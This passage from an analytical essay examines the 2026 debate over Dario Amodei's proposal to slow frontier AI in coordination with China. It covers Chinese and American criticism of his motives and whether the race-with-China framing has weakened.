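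Ma attributed the talk to interests and Zhou to something closer to national feeling, and both had some evidence. Amodei openly wants to preserve the American lead and restrict Chinese access to chips, and so do the officials who rejected his plan. But they may also have other aims. Amodei set out four levels of possible cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, although he thought a pause unlikely. Global Times is a poor source on whether his fear of accidents is sincere, because it defends its own side and printed nobody who disagreed.

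A longer article in Global Times focused on money. Amodei's essay came out the day after Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion in a public share sale, at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, suggested that Anthropic could use talk of caution to excuse slower revenue growth. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, argued that compulsory audits and tests would burden small companies more than large ones. Global Times also noted that Anthropic had bought an enormous amount of computing power for the coming decade, and cited The Wall Street Journal's observation that the company had not slowed its own work.

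Sacks, who had by then left the White House, made a similar charge. In a post that Global Times quotes, he called the proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning that the companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors. "Stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic," he wrote. Sacks, a leading opponent of regulation, was accusing companies of talking about safety to obtain regulation, whereas critics of the industry in 2025 had accused them of talking about China to avoid it. Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Unlike Sacks, Karpf wanted stronger outside regulation and objected to letting the industry police itself.

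The charge of capture fits some parts of the plan better than others. Evaluators and audits would cost a start-up proportionally more, but a limit on how fast the best models improve would restrain Anthropic too, even if it also protected the company's lead. The timing of the share sale is hard to interpret. Investors might be impressed that Anthropic's products are powerful enough to frighten its chief executive, or they might worry that its business will slow. The company's purchases of computing power and its continued work do not show that Amodei was insincere, because it will use much of that power to serve customers and he had said that pacing did not mean halting training.

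None of these charges explains why Amodei tied the slowdown to China. He could have proposed audits and speed limits without mentioning it. He may have included China because he believes the danger is real, as his earlier statements suggest, because he knew opponents would immediately ask what Beijing would do, or for both reasons. He told CBS News that China's refusal to slow would be the "toughest dilemma" in his plan.

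Some American companies now have a reason to resist the race framing. Global Times says nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed possible restrictions on Chinese open models, which many firms use because they are cheap. The companies may have objected only to this policy, and might still say that America should win. But businesses that depend on Chinese models are a new kind of interest group in this debate, and could become more important if those models keep improving.

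### How far the predictions came true

The earlier predictions for AI were that the framing would probably survive visible danger whatever was sustaining it, so its survival in 2026 is weak evidence for any one explanation. The way Amodei used it is more informative. If national feeling sustains the framing, people should think the danger is worse in a rival's hands. Amodei wrote that American companies were carefully preventing risks that Chinese projects would run, but acknowledged in the same essay that AI agents had caused incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Unless he has good evidence that Chinese laboratories are more careless, the contrast flatters American companies. However, an executive defending his own industry might have drawn the same contrast without any national feeling.

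The mixed account expected people to keep racing towards a new goal, such as building safe AI first. Amodei came close to this, but in November he wrote that his "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wants companies to compete by setting a good example, and to stay ahead of China so that they have time to do it.

It is much harder to say what happened to the companies' interests. A clean test would require sponsors to stop gaining from the framing, and they did not. An executive who asks for rules no longer needs to cite China as an argument against them, but he does need to answer people like Johnson, and accepting their premise is an easy way to do that. Anthropic also still gains from restrictions on Chinese companies, so its interest in the framing may have changed form without weakening.

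The talks were also an imperfect test of national feeling, because presidents can negotiate while voters remain hostile, and American hostility to China was already falling before the talks. Under the mixed account, race talk should disappear from political speeches before it disappears from agencies. Trump left China out of his Shenzhen speech in the same week that the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. This fits the prediction, but politeness as a guest would explain the omission equally well.

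In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argued that governments should instead describe the danger in terms of what both countries stand to lose. He doubted that China would negotiate with people who called it a "grave danger", and cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperation against common threats. He acknowledged that the study was about the public, not political leaders. If an American company leader had adopted his approach in September and still persuaded people in Washington, it would have been good evidence that the race framing was losing influence.

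Ten weeks is a short time for a ten-year-old habit to change. The Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's share sale, the summits, the midterm elections and the scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive also overlapped, so nobody could confidently attribute a change in language to any one of them. Quotations from a few famous people cannot show whether the framing became more or less common. To find out, researchers would need to count references to a race with China in the same newspapers, hearings and company statements before and after 12 September. They would also need to separate those references from references to competition between companies, which CSET's earlier counts did not do, and to compare what politicians say at home with what they say abroad. Trump is due to meet Xi again in mid-December, when he hosts the G20 summit in Miami.
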